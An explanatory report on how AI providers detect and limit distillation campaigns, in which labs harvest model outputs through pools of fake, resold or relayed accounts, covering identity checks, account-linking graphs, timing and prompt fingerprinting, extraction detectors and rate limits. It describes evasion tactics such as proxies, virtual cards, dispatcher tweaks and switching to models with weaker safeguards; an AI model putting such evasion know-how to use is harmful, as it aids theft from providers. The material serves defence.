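A business registry can confirm that a company exists and that its address is correct, but a distiller can register a real company to pass this check. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shell company behind MiniMax's reseller went through a business check, but one that only confirmed its registration would have found nothing false. The provider would have to find out who owned the company, who paid its bills and who used the account.

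Some companies don't hide their ownership behind a shell company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that businesses from restricted countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Looking up a customer's parent company would expose an openly owned subsidiary, but it would be much less useful against a shell company with a hired director.

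### Giving new accounts less access

A provider can also let a new customer in but limit how much the account can do until it has built up a record of normal use and paid bills. This limits the damage when a sign-up check fails. It also changes how much a distiller pays for each exchange:

sign-up cost per exchange = cost of one attempt ÷ (share of attempts that succeed × exchanges before the ban)

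At the average price of an American phone number and a 21 per cent success rate, each working account costs about $1.24. Suppose the provider bans it after ten days. The table compares this account with one that also needs a borrowed identity and costs a hypothetical $50 in total. The comparison uses two of Alibaba's activity levels, the spring campaign's average of 26 exchanges a day and the later peak of about 860.

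| Cost of a working account | Sign-up cost per million exchanges at 26 a day | At 860 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $1.24, phone check only | $4,800 | $140 |
| $50, with a borrowed identity | $192,000 | $5,800 |

An identity check raises a distiller's costs much more when each account can do little before the provider bans it. Without limits on new accounts, even a fairly expensive identity would add less than a cent to the cost of each exchange.

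Low starting limits also cause problems for legitimate customers, such as a company launching an app, which may need thousands of requests on its first day and would have to ask for an exception. Account merchants can also use accounts lightly for a few months and sell them once their limits have risen, which would probably make older accounts more expensive. NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but an account prepared this way wouldn't be new.

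Providers can restrict features as well as usage volume. Anthropic's preserved thinking, which stops customers from editing what comes before Claude's hidden reasoning, applies to new API accounts. OpenAI has required even customers in its highest usage tier to complete verification for some models, so a long payment history doesn't always replace proof of identity.

### Reserving a model for vetted customers

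A provider can go further and offer a model only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI does this for the more permissive models in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, although it had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs against its public models since February.

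The lack of known attempts on Mythos is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that vetting works, because the labs had easier targets and may simply have chosen those. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which anyone in a supported country could use, to train its Kimi-K3 model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. If every strong model required vetting, distillers would have more reason to buy identities or recruit an approved customer. Anthropic could also have missed an attempt on Mythos, particularly one made through a trusted customer's account.

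Vetting is also easier for a small programme. Suppose one approved customer in 1,000 would secretly rent out their account. A programme with 200 customers would probably have none. A service with 10 million would have about 10,000, enough for two pools the size of Alibaba's first pool. A provider can interview 200 companies and watch their usage closely, but it can't do this for millions of people who pay $20 a month.

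### The objection from privacy and access

Identity checks require many honest people to hand over sensitive documents so that a provider can catch a few dishonest ones. If face scans leak, people can't change their faces as they would a password. Some people also have good reasons to keep their names separate from their conversations with an AI model, which may cover their health, legal problems or a dispute with their employer.

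Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information it needs and uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the images users submit. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example during an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems or train its models on them. This addresses concerns about Anthropic's own use of the data, but users still have to trust Persona's security, and the law may require Anthropic to disclose the data.

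Checks can also go wrong. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a long-standing customer complained that the system had accepted their ID but refused them access, without a reason or a second chance. Developers in another thread, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, described getting stuck after one failed attempt, though at least one eventually got through. People who succeed have little reason to post, so we can't use these complaints to estimate how often checks fail. OpenAI says that staff can't override a result or give further details about a decision, so a customer rejected by mistake has little information about what went wrong. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for people who still can't verify their identity.

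Some honest users can't pass these checks. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported country, a step users can't skip. People without a passport or other accepted photo ID are also excluded. Anthropic says it bars certain regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks, and that companies controlled by authoritarian governments may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. That concern applies more strongly to a large Chinese technology company than to a student in Shanghai.

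Excluding these people can also help distillers. A student who can't open an account may go to a reseller instead, which adds money and ordinary traffic to the account pools that distillers use.

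## Linking the accounts of one campaign

A fake account that gets past the sign-up checks may never do anything unusual. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests a day each, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch them would also flag a large share of honest customers.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, added 50 simulated distillation accounts to weeks of real chatbot traffic and had each send as many queries as a typical user. Detectors that scored each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1 per cent of weeks. When every fake account sent maths problems from the same public dataset, a detector that compared accounts with one another caught the campaign in 93 per cent of weeks.

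Accounts in a campaign usually have something in common, because the same people pay for them, run them and want the same data. Providers can look for these connections in payment and network records, the timing of requests and the prompts.

### Building a graph of accounts

Fraud teams record connections in a graph, where each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that share a detail. The usual procedure has five steps:

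1. Collect each account's payment cards, devices, network addresses, email domain and times of activity.
2. Join accounts that share a detail, and give the link more weight if the detail is rare.
3. Remove the weak links and find the groups of accounts that remain connected.
4. Have someone review each group for an innocent explanation, such as a company or a university.
5. Act on the whole group at once.

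Without the weights, the graph would be useless, because millions of strangers share a browser version or a mobile network. One common choice of weight is

w = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

where N is the number of accounts on the service and n is the number that have the detail. The figures below are invented, for a service with 1 million accounts.

| Shared detail | Accounts that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
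| Payment card | 4 | 5.4 |
| Device fingerprint | 25 | 4.6 |
| Throwaway email domain | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| Address of a popular VPN | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| Card issuer | 50,000 | 1.3 |

Suppose the provider joins two accounts when the weights of the details they share add up to at least 5. A shared card is enough by itself. A shared email domain and VPN address come to 4.7, which isn't enough, but a shared card issuer would bring the total to 6. Like the sign-up score, this total treats the details as independent, so the provider could join two privacy-conscious strangers who share all three.

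The residential proxies and virtual cards in Alibaba's first pool help its accounts avoid strong links, leaving weaker ones such as a shared card issuer. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, Moonshot used several account types and access routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. A provider may have recorded hardly any details that it could compare between a cloud customer and a monthly subscriber.

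Groups can also grow too large. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, all three fall into one group even though the first and third have nothing in common. A computer in an internet café could connect a reseller's accounts to those of dozens of students. Reviewers can look for accounts that are the only link between two groups and split the groups there.

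Banning linked accounts together matters because a reseller who loses them one at a time can work out which cards or proxies gave them away and change them on the rest. OpenAI bans entire networks at once, totalling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元. A lab may still have other accounts in reserve, as Alibaba did when it moved to its second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation, so that it can act against everything the organisation controls.

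### How Facebook grouped accounts by their actions

Facebook had a similar problem with accounts that sold fake likes and followers. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's solution, SynchroTrap, which groups accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. Fake accounts tend to do this because customers want their likes by a deadline and the seller has a limited number of machines.

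SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page that the account liked or the internet address it used. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The system then calculates how similar the accounts are:

similarity = m ÷ (a + b − m)

Here a and b are the numbers of actions by the two accounts, and m is the number that match. If two accounts log in from the same address, one ten times and the other 12, and eight of the logins match, the similarity is 8 ÷ 14, or 57 per cent. SynchroTrap joins every pair above a threshold and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. To avoid comparing every pair of users on Facebook, it compares only accounts that acted on the same object. Facebook's security team ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because almost all the accounts in larger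 groups turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected a random sample and confirmed that over 99 per cent of it was malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed most of these accounts. Staff inspected only flagged accounts, so we don't know how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

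Many of the accounts were hijacked. Of those that staff reviewed for installing rogue apps, attackers had taken over 43 per cent with malware and 21 per cent by tricking their owners, while 29 per cent were fakes. SynchroTrap could catch both hijacked and fake accounts because it compares accounts with each other and needs no record of an owner's earlier logins. Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, since the owner might have taken the others. An AI provider could similarly ban the new accounts in a group and sign intruders out of those with a long, ordinary history.

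Facebook asked the users of suspected accounts to pass a test, such as typing in distorted letters or a code from a text message. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the accounts that SynchroTrap detected reappeared in a suspicious group at least once, because someone had passed the test.

Attackers can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues prove that only a limited number of accounts can use one address before some pair becomes too similar, but their bound is too loose to be useful. For a week divided into one-hour periods, it allows more than 10⁴⁹ accounts per address. The main obstacle is that spreading out costs money and takes time. The delay is a serious problem for someone who has promised 10,000 likes within days, but a distiller may be able to wait a month.

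SynchroTrap would need changes to work on distillation. Accounts that sell likes all have to visit the customer's page, but distillation accounts have no such shared target. A provider could use a payment card, a network address or a repeated prompt as the shared object. SynchroTrap might also need a lower minimum cluster size, because Zhipu ran one ten-day operation through only 273 accounts.

### Accounts that take turns

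When one program spreads requests over many accounts, the accounts may take turns. Khilar studied the resulting pattern in a second paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). The dispatcher is the part of the distiller's software that chooses an account for each request. Most scripts wait for a complete answer before sending the next request, so the number of requests in progress stays close to the number of running copies of the script.

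Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = variance of the pool's total ÷ sum of the variances of its accounts

where the total is the number of requests in progress across the pool at any moment. Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts and are always busy. Each account is in use 20 per cent of the time, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. The pool's total is always eight, so its variance is zero and R is 0. If 40 unrelated people used their accounts just as often, the total would usually drift between about three and 13, and R would be close to 1. Real scripts pause between requests, which puts R somewhere in between.

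Timing works best when a provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar inserted simulated pools of accounts into the logs of a real AI service, among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts, and gave the detector a fifth of each pool's accounts as known members. With 20 minutes of traffic, for several kinds of dispatcher, the detector ranked a random remaining member of the pool above a random outsider at least 92 per cent of the time. The method also found two groups already in the logs, with 46 and 56 accounts and nearly identical request counts, which Khilar identifies as relays.

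The results were worse without known accounts to start from, and a blind search of the same logs didn't find the inserted pools. Distillers can also change their software to avoid detection. Random waits of up to 30 seconds didn't hide a dispatcher that rotated through accounts, but tying each copy of the script to one account did. This didn't reduce the volume of data collected when usage limits were loose. When limits were tight and the distiller could run few requests in parallel, it collected only 55 to 61 per cent as much data as it did with rotation.

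A provider can also test a suspected link between two accounts directly. It delays the end of some randomly chosen answers to one account by a fraction of a second. If the other account's next request tends to arrive late after the delayed answers but not after the rest, the same program is probably controlling both accounts. Ordinary changes in traffic can't explain the result, because only the provider knew which answers it would delay.

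But a company that spreads one queue of jobs across ten of its own API keys produces the same pattern. Khilar's timing study included such a company, and the detector linked its keys as readily as it linked a distiller's.

### One template behind many prompts

Email providers faced this kind of dispersal long ago in "snowshoe" spam, where a spammer spreads messages over so many addresses and domains that none sends enough to get blocked. The name comes from the way a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight over the snow. Proxy resellers do the same with accounts. Spam filters respond by comparing the messages themselves, since a spammer with 5,000 addresses is probably advertising the same product from all of them.

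Anthropic published an approximate example of the prompts it saw in distillation campaigns. It begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge." The rest is a request for insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write this, so a single copy is not evidence of distillation, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all used to target the same narrow skill.

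A filter can find such variations by breaking each prompt into overlapping runs of words and comparing the runs. The sentence above has 13 words and therefore 11 runs of three. If a distiller changes "data analyst" to "financial analyst", three runs change and eight stay the same. The two versions then share 8 of their 14 distinct runs, so their similarity is again 57 per cent. Two unrelated prompts would normally share almost none.

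No provider can compare every pair among a billion prompts, so the filter reduces each prompt to a short fingerprint. It uses a fixed scrambling formula to turn every run of words in the prompt into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with 100 different formulas gives each prompt a fingerprint of 100 numbers, and two prompts that are 57 per cent similar will match on about 57 of them. The filter then compares only prompts that share some of these numbers.

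Word fingerprints miss a template that someone has completely rewritten, but embeddings can help find it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "You are a seasoned statistician" and "you are an expert data analyst" would have similar embeddings, although they share few words. Prompts from real statisticians would have similar embeddings too, so this method produces more false matches than word fingerprints.

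Many accounts share templates for innocent reasons. Everyone who uses the same coding tool sends its built-in instructions with each request, and thousands of people copy prompts from the same tutorial. A provider can exclude well-known templates and give more weight to rare ones, as it does with payment details. Alibaba made this fairly easy in its spring and summer campaign by adding one fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

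The comparison with spam has limits. People who receive spam report it, which gives filters a constant supply of confirmed examples, but only the model receives a distiller's prompts, so there are no recipients to report them. Spam also usually has to include a link or phone number that the spammer can't vary freely, while a distiller can ask for the same skill in many ways. And when labs relay their own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the prompts may not share a template.

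### Academic detectors of model extraction

Researchers call any attempt to copy a model by querying it "model extraction", and most early detectors protected image classifiers. PRADA, from 2019, measures the distance between each of a customer's queries and the most similar earlier query from that customer. For ordinary customers, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they don't.

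PRADA's original procedure doesn't carry over well to text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied it to embeddings of text queries. It flagged 52 per cent of ordinary users and 49 per cent of attackers, which is no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues propose testing a batch of traffic instead of a single customer. Their detector takes 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or many, and compares their embeddings with those of normal queries. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

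MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches contain the same mix of subjects, a query is about as similar to those in the other batch as to those in its own, and the result is close to zero. The result rises when the new batch contains many queries of a kind rare in normal traffic. The researchers set the alarm threshold using normal traffic alone, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

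The tests covered 14 combinations of attack and normal queries, with the attack diluted to different degrees. The table compares MMD with an adapted version of PRADA and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic.

| Attacker's share of the batch | MMD | Mahalanobis | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14% | 7% |
| 5% | 59% | 71% | 19% |
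| 10% | 94% | 83% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The top rows matter most for a provider, because even Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would be less than 5 per cent of the traffic on a service that handles more than 60 million. The provider would have to divide its traffic before testing it, for example by running the detector separately on each group of linked accounts. But the groups can't be too small. On five of the combinations, MMD detected a 5 per cent share 74 per cent of the time with 1,500 queries, but only about 1 per cent of the time with 100.

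MMD performed much worse in Khilar's tests with real chatbot users. It caught 60 per cent of the campaigns that used the public maths dataset and raised false alarms in 12 per cent of weeks, although its threshold was meant to allow 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues had taken their reference queries and normal test queries from the same collections, whereas in Khilar's data people's interests changed from week to week, so ordinary traffic often looked different from earlier traffic.

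Khilar's own best detector looks for accounts whose queries differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and ignores how far each one differs. This helps when a distiller mixes in ordinary questions, because an account that sends half maths problems and half recipes differs less from normal traffic but still in the same direction as the campaign's other accounts. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside, the detector caught the undiluted maths campaign every week. In the main test, it caught 57 per cent of half-diluted campaigns, with false alarms in about 2 per cent of weeks.

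Its weaknesses would matter a great deal in practice:

- The 50 fake accounts made up between 14 and 50 per cent of all the accounts in each test. When fakes were 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms low. A pool of 5,000 on a service with 10 million accounts would be 0.05 per cent.
- A campaign that grew slowly became part of what the detector had learned to treat as normal. Detection of the undiluted campaign fell from 98 to 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues found a related problem when attack queries made up 5 per cent of their reference data, which pushed false alarms to 63 per cent.
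- People testing a model looked like distillers. When ten ordinary accounts worked through a standard set of maths problems, the detector raised an alarm every week.
- Khilar did not simulate relays. If a relay's accounts send the same mixture of questions as real users do, no detector that looks only at questions can separate them.

Avoiding detection can make the harvested data less useful. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each kind of campaign. The easily detected maths campaign raised its score on a school maths test by 10.4 points, and the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. However, this result comes from one very small model on one test. Another small model, which could already do the maths and only needed to learn the answer format, gained just as much from campaigns disguised as ordinary traffic.

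These detectors may be more useful for starting an investigation than for finding a whole campaign. When one of Khilar's earlier versions raised an alarm, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged were fake, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the fake accounts present. The provider could then look for accounts connected to those by payment, timing or prompts. Given 30 per cent of the fake accounts, Khilar's best method recovered at least 96 per cent of the full set, but it was also given the campaign's size and used a threshold chosen with knowledge of which accounts were fake.

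### What a group is doing, and for whom

A group of linked accounts could belong to a distiller, a reseller serving thousands of hobbyists, or a company that pays for its employees' accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring the subscription-to-usage ratio, new accounts that immediately hit their limit, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation in a single account. For example, a programmer who subscribes to meet a deadline may well hit the limit on the first day.

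The signs are stronger evidence when many accounts in a group show them. If 5 per cent of new customers normally reach their limit on the first day, about two in a group of 40 should do so. If 35 do, the group probably isn't 40 separate people trying out a new subscription. It could still be a software company that has just bought plans for its staff, which a reviewer might confirm by checking the company's name and asking what it is building.

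Finding out which lab is behind a group takes different evidence. Anthropic says it attributed its February cases with high confidence, and describes some of what it relied on:

| Lab | What Anthropic reported | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | The accounts belonged to one operation |
| DeepSeek | Request metadata that led to particular researchers | DeepSeek staff were involved |
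| Moonshot | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Moonshot staff were involved |
| MiniMax | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans | MiniMax was preparing a model with this data |
| MiniMax | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | One organisation was directing the accounts |

Metadata that identifies a person is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, since a reseller's unrelated customers would have no reason to send details belonging to a senior Moonshot employee. However, a few employees may have used Claude privately through the same reseller as the distillers. Timing is weaker evidence by itself. Many companies release models every few months, so a busy period of requests will often come shortly before some company's launch, and many ordinary customers switch to a new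 model on the day it appears. Timing is more useful when the same accounts also have links to the company's servers.

Anthropic also used matching internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Johnson says OpenAI likewise offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the July campaign to Moonshot. The companies have a good reason to withhold evidence, because a lab that knew which detail had exposed its staff could remove it next time. But they also compete with the labs they accuse, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

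A provider can ban a pool of fake accounts without knowing which lab is behind it, but needs to identify the lab to connect that pool with the lab's other pools. Identifying the lab is harder when several labs use the same reseller, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did, because their accounts share the reseller's payment methods and proxies. The prompts and metadata in individual requests may then be the only way to tell the labs apart.

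### How often a flag is right

Distillers' accounts are a tiny share of all accounts, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. The share of flags that are correct is

correct share = d × B ÷ (d × B + f × (N − B))

where N is the number of accounts on the service, B is the number of bad ones, d is the share of bad accounts that the detector catches and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose a service has 5,000 bad accounts, about the size of Alibaba's first pool, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones.

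| Accounts on the service | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| 10 million | 4,750 | 9,995 | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the larger service has ten times as many honest customers who could be wrongly flagged. If that service automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about two honest customers for each distiller.

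Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its classifier of attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The effect of this rate depends on whether it is measured per request or per account. If it were 0.1 per cent of requests and errors were independent, a programmer who sends 500 requests a day would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false flag each day. A provider could block a single flagged request with little disruption to the customer, but would need to see a pattern before banning the account.

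Requiring a second kind of evidence greatly reduces the number of honest customers the provider acts against. Suppose the provider on the larger service acts only when a flagged account has a strong link to another flagged account, and that 90 per cent of flagged distillers and 1 per cent of flagged honest customers have such a link. It would then act against 4,275 distillers and about 100 honest customers, so 98 per cent of the accounts it acted against would belong to distillers.

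That calculation assumes that honest customers set off the detector independently, but they don't always. If 300 employees of one company test a model with the same questions, on the same office network and the same company card, the detector may flag all of them. The second check would then flag them too, because their accounts really are linked. A reviewer who misjudges the group would ban 300 honest customers at once.

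## Rate limits, quotas and prices

Usage limits apply to every customer, so a provider can enforce them without first identifying a distiller's accounts. Slowing down an honest customer also does less harm than banning one. But providers set most of their limits to protect their servers, and a distiller with enough accounts can keep each one far below them.

### How limits work

A rate limit restricts how much a customer can do in a short period. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists requests per minute, requests per day and tokens per minute among its measures. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each family of models. Quotas cover longer periods. For example, a customer on Anthropic's Start tier, its lowest standard level, can spend up to $500 a month through the API. A concurrency limit restricts how many requests a customer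 can have in progress at once.

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket. When the limit is on requests, each token in the bucket is a permit to send one, not a piece of text. The bucket refills at a steady rate:

b = min(C, b₀ + r × t)

Here b is the number of permits available now, b₀ is the number left after the last request, t is the number of seconds since then, r is the number added each second, and C is the most the bucket can hold. If there are enough permits, the service accepts the request and subtracts the permits used. Otherwise it returns an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait.

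A limit of 60 requests a minute adds one permit to the bucket each second (r = 1). If the bucket can hold 60 permits, a program that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one a second. If it can hold only one, the program can send only one request a second from the start. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is within the limit.

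OpenAI sets rate limits mainly to share access fairly and keep its servers from being overloaded. It also mentions abuse, but its example in *How to handle rate limits* is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service. Anthropic gives both misuse and capacity as reasons for its limits, and sets lower limits for new customers partly to prevent fraud.

Claude's standard limits reflect the cost of running the model. The input limit excludes text that Anthropic has recently processed and cached, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80 per cent of the text comes from the cache. This makes sense for managing capacity, because cached text costs less to process. But repeated text is also a common sign of distillation, and here it raises the customer's effective limit.

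### How much each account sends

Dividing each campaign's published total by its number of accounts and days gives a rough daily rate per account. The figures for the July campaign that OpenAI reported come from *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026). The dates and totals for the other campaigns are those given earlier.

| Campaign | Exchanges ÷ accounts ÷ days | Per account per day |
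|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July peak | 16,000 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 ÷ 5,380 ÷ 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 ÷ 1,500 ÷ 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, spring | 28.8 million ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu's reasoning pipeline | 770,609 ÷ 273 ÷ 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba's later peak | 3 million ÷ 3,500 ÷ 1 | 860 |

These averages could be well below what an active account sent. They are calculated as if every account worked for the whole period, but distillers lose accounts and replace them. If Alibaba's spring accounts had lasted only ten days each, they would have sent about 115 exchanges a day each. The OpenAI figure covers only attempts to extract reasoning, so the same accounts may have sent other requests too. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during its ten-day operation, including those in the table. If the same 273 accounts sent them all, each averaged about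 1,100 a day.

Even so, most of these rates look ordinary. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. The first four campaigns in the table averaged no more requests per account than a fairly active person would send. Alibaba's accounts, at their peak, each sent fewer requests than a busy coding agent would.

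The published API limits are far higher still. On the Start tier, a customer can currently send 1,000 requests a minute to the Claude Opus 4 models, or 1.44 million a day. Under that limit alone, three accounts could have sent all of Alibaba's peak traffic of three million exchanges a day. A limit on concurrent requests would have had little effect either. Three million exchanges a day is about 35 a second, so if each took a minute, roughly 2,100 would have been in progress at any moment, which is less than one per account.

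The monthly spending cap is tighter, though its effect depends on the length of the exchanges. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to the third-party *Anthropic + Claude Reference*. An exchange with a 500-token question and a 700-token answer costs $0.02, so the $500 cap pays for 25,000 of them. An account sending 860 a day would reach the cap in 29 days. If the question and answer were 5,000 tokens each, an exchange would cost $0.15 and the account would reach the cap in about four days. Anthropic's spending cap might have restricted Alibaba's busiest accounts, if they were on this tier and the same cap applied at the time.

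Subscriptions have separate limits, and Anthropic restricts how much a subscriber can use Claude in a five-hour session. In April 2026 it also stopped flat-rate subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, an open-source tool for running agents continuously, and moved that use to pay-as-you-go billing. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) attributes the change to limited computing capacity. The change should also reduce how much Claude output a distiller can get for $20 a month, at least through tools of this kind.

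A provider could set much lower limits. A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have affected Zhipu's pipeline and Alibaba's peak, and possibly Alibaba's spring campaign if its accounts were short-lived. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to maintain its peak volume. The extra accounts would have been a real expense, but Alibaba had already used about 25,000 in the spring. The same cap would stop a programmer's coding agent before the end of the morning. Slowing Moonshot's relay would require a cap of fewer than six exchanges per account per day, which would make Claude almost useless to everyone else.

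### Limits that several accounts share

A provider can apply one limit to several accounts together. Anthropic already does a simple version of this by applying its API limits to a whole organisation, so creating more keys or workspaces doesn't increase the total. Someone who wants a larger allowance without asking Anthropic for it has to open accounts that look like separate organisations.

A large operation can get round limits on individual organisations by spreading its traffic across many of them. In a case unrelated to distillation, AI characters on a network of fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million Claude messages in two weeks through what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway organisations.

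A provider could make all accounts that share a payment card or device draw on one allowance, and do the same for accounts linked by weaker evidence, such as similar prompts and timing. Zhipu's pipeline, for example, sent about 77,000 exchanges a day through 273 accounts. A daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have slowed any of them, but the same limit applied to the whole group would have cut Zhipu's volume by almost 99 per cent.

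That result depends on finding nearly all the accounts. If the provider had linked only half of them, Zhipu could have moved the work to the other half. Those accounts would then have sent about 560 exchanges each per day, still well below the limit of 1,000 for an unlinked account. With a limit of 300, they could have handled only about 41,000 exchanges a day in total. Group limits therefore work better when individual accounts have little unused allowance.

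Limits suit uncertain cases better than bans. If a provider wrongly links the accounts of 300 employees of one company, a shared limit will annoy them, but they can prove who they are and ask for a higher limit. A distiller would have to invent a believable company to do the same. However, a shared limit may warn a distiller that the provider has linked the accounts.

#### Letting new accounts grow slowly

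Anthropic may start a new organisation in its Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the standard ones, and raises those limits automatically as the organisation builds up a history. OpenAI's limits rise with a customer's total credit purchases, according to its *Is API usage subject to any rate limits*. Respan's *OpenAI API rate limits* gives the current thresholds as $5, $100 and $500. An earlier version of the tiers, reproduced by ScriptByAI, also required customers to wait seven to 30 days after their first payment to reach the higher levels.

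The waiting period was probably a greater obstacle to distillers than the spending threshold. A distiller who buys $500 of credit to get a higher limit can still spend it on requests, so the threshold costs nothing extra if the account stays open long enough. The waiting period requires the distiller to keep an account open and undetected for 30 days, and to do so again for each replacement.

Suppose a provider allows 20 requests a day in an account's first week and doubles the allowance every week. An account that the provider bans after ten days could send at most 260 requests. Without the limit, it could have sent 8,600 at Alibaba's peak rate, so the distiller would need about 33 times as many accounts for the same volume. But the limit would have little effect on an account sending 26 requests a day, whose ten-day total would fall only from 260 to 218.

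### Borrowing delays from email

Email servers delay unknown or suspicious senders in two ways. With greylisting, the server temporarily refuses the first message from a sender it doesn't know. Ordinary mail servers try again after a few minutes, but much spam software moves on to the next address. With tarpitting, the server responds very slowly to suspicious senders, which keeps their connections busy and reduces how many messages they can send.

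Greylisting is unlikely to work well on an AI service. It depends on spammers using cruder software than everyone else, but a distiller can use the same software as any other customer. Anthropic's programming library automatically retries failed requests, so a program built with it would get past greylisting.

Tarpitting, which deliberately delays responses, works less well against distillation accounts than against spammers because distillation accounts spend much of the day idle. Spammers lose money when a machine that could send thousands of messages an hour sends only a few. Even at Alibaba's peak, an account had to send only one request every 100 seconds, so a 30-second delay wouldn't have reduced the volume if each answer took less than 70 seconds.

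Delays would be more of a nuisance to labs that relay their customers' requests to Claude, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did, because those customers are waiting for an answer. A coding tool that pauses for an extra 30 seconds at every step soon becomes unpleasant to use. Relays are also hard to detect by volume or prompt content, so delays could usefully complement other methods. But the provider would have to suspect an account before slowing it down, since delaying everyone would drive away its own customers.

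### What a usable example costs

Limits and bans can also make distillation more expensive. A simple model of the cost is

cost per usable example = (price per request + account cost ÷ requests before the ban) ÷ share of responses that are usable

A response might be unusable because the provider blocked the request, the answer lacks the reasoning the distiller wanted, or its quality is too poor. The table uses illustrative inputs of $0.02 per request and $10 per account.

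| Usable responses | Ban after 1,000 requests | Ban after 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.03 | $0.22 |
| 10% | $0.30 | $2.20 |

Banning accounts sooner makes each example about seven times as expensive, and making 90 per cent of responses useless makes it ten times as expensive. Together they raise the cost per example from 3 cents to $2.20. Raising prices would achieve much less. With both defences in place, doubling the price of a request would double every honest customer's bill but raise the distiller's cost per example only from $2.20 to $2.40.

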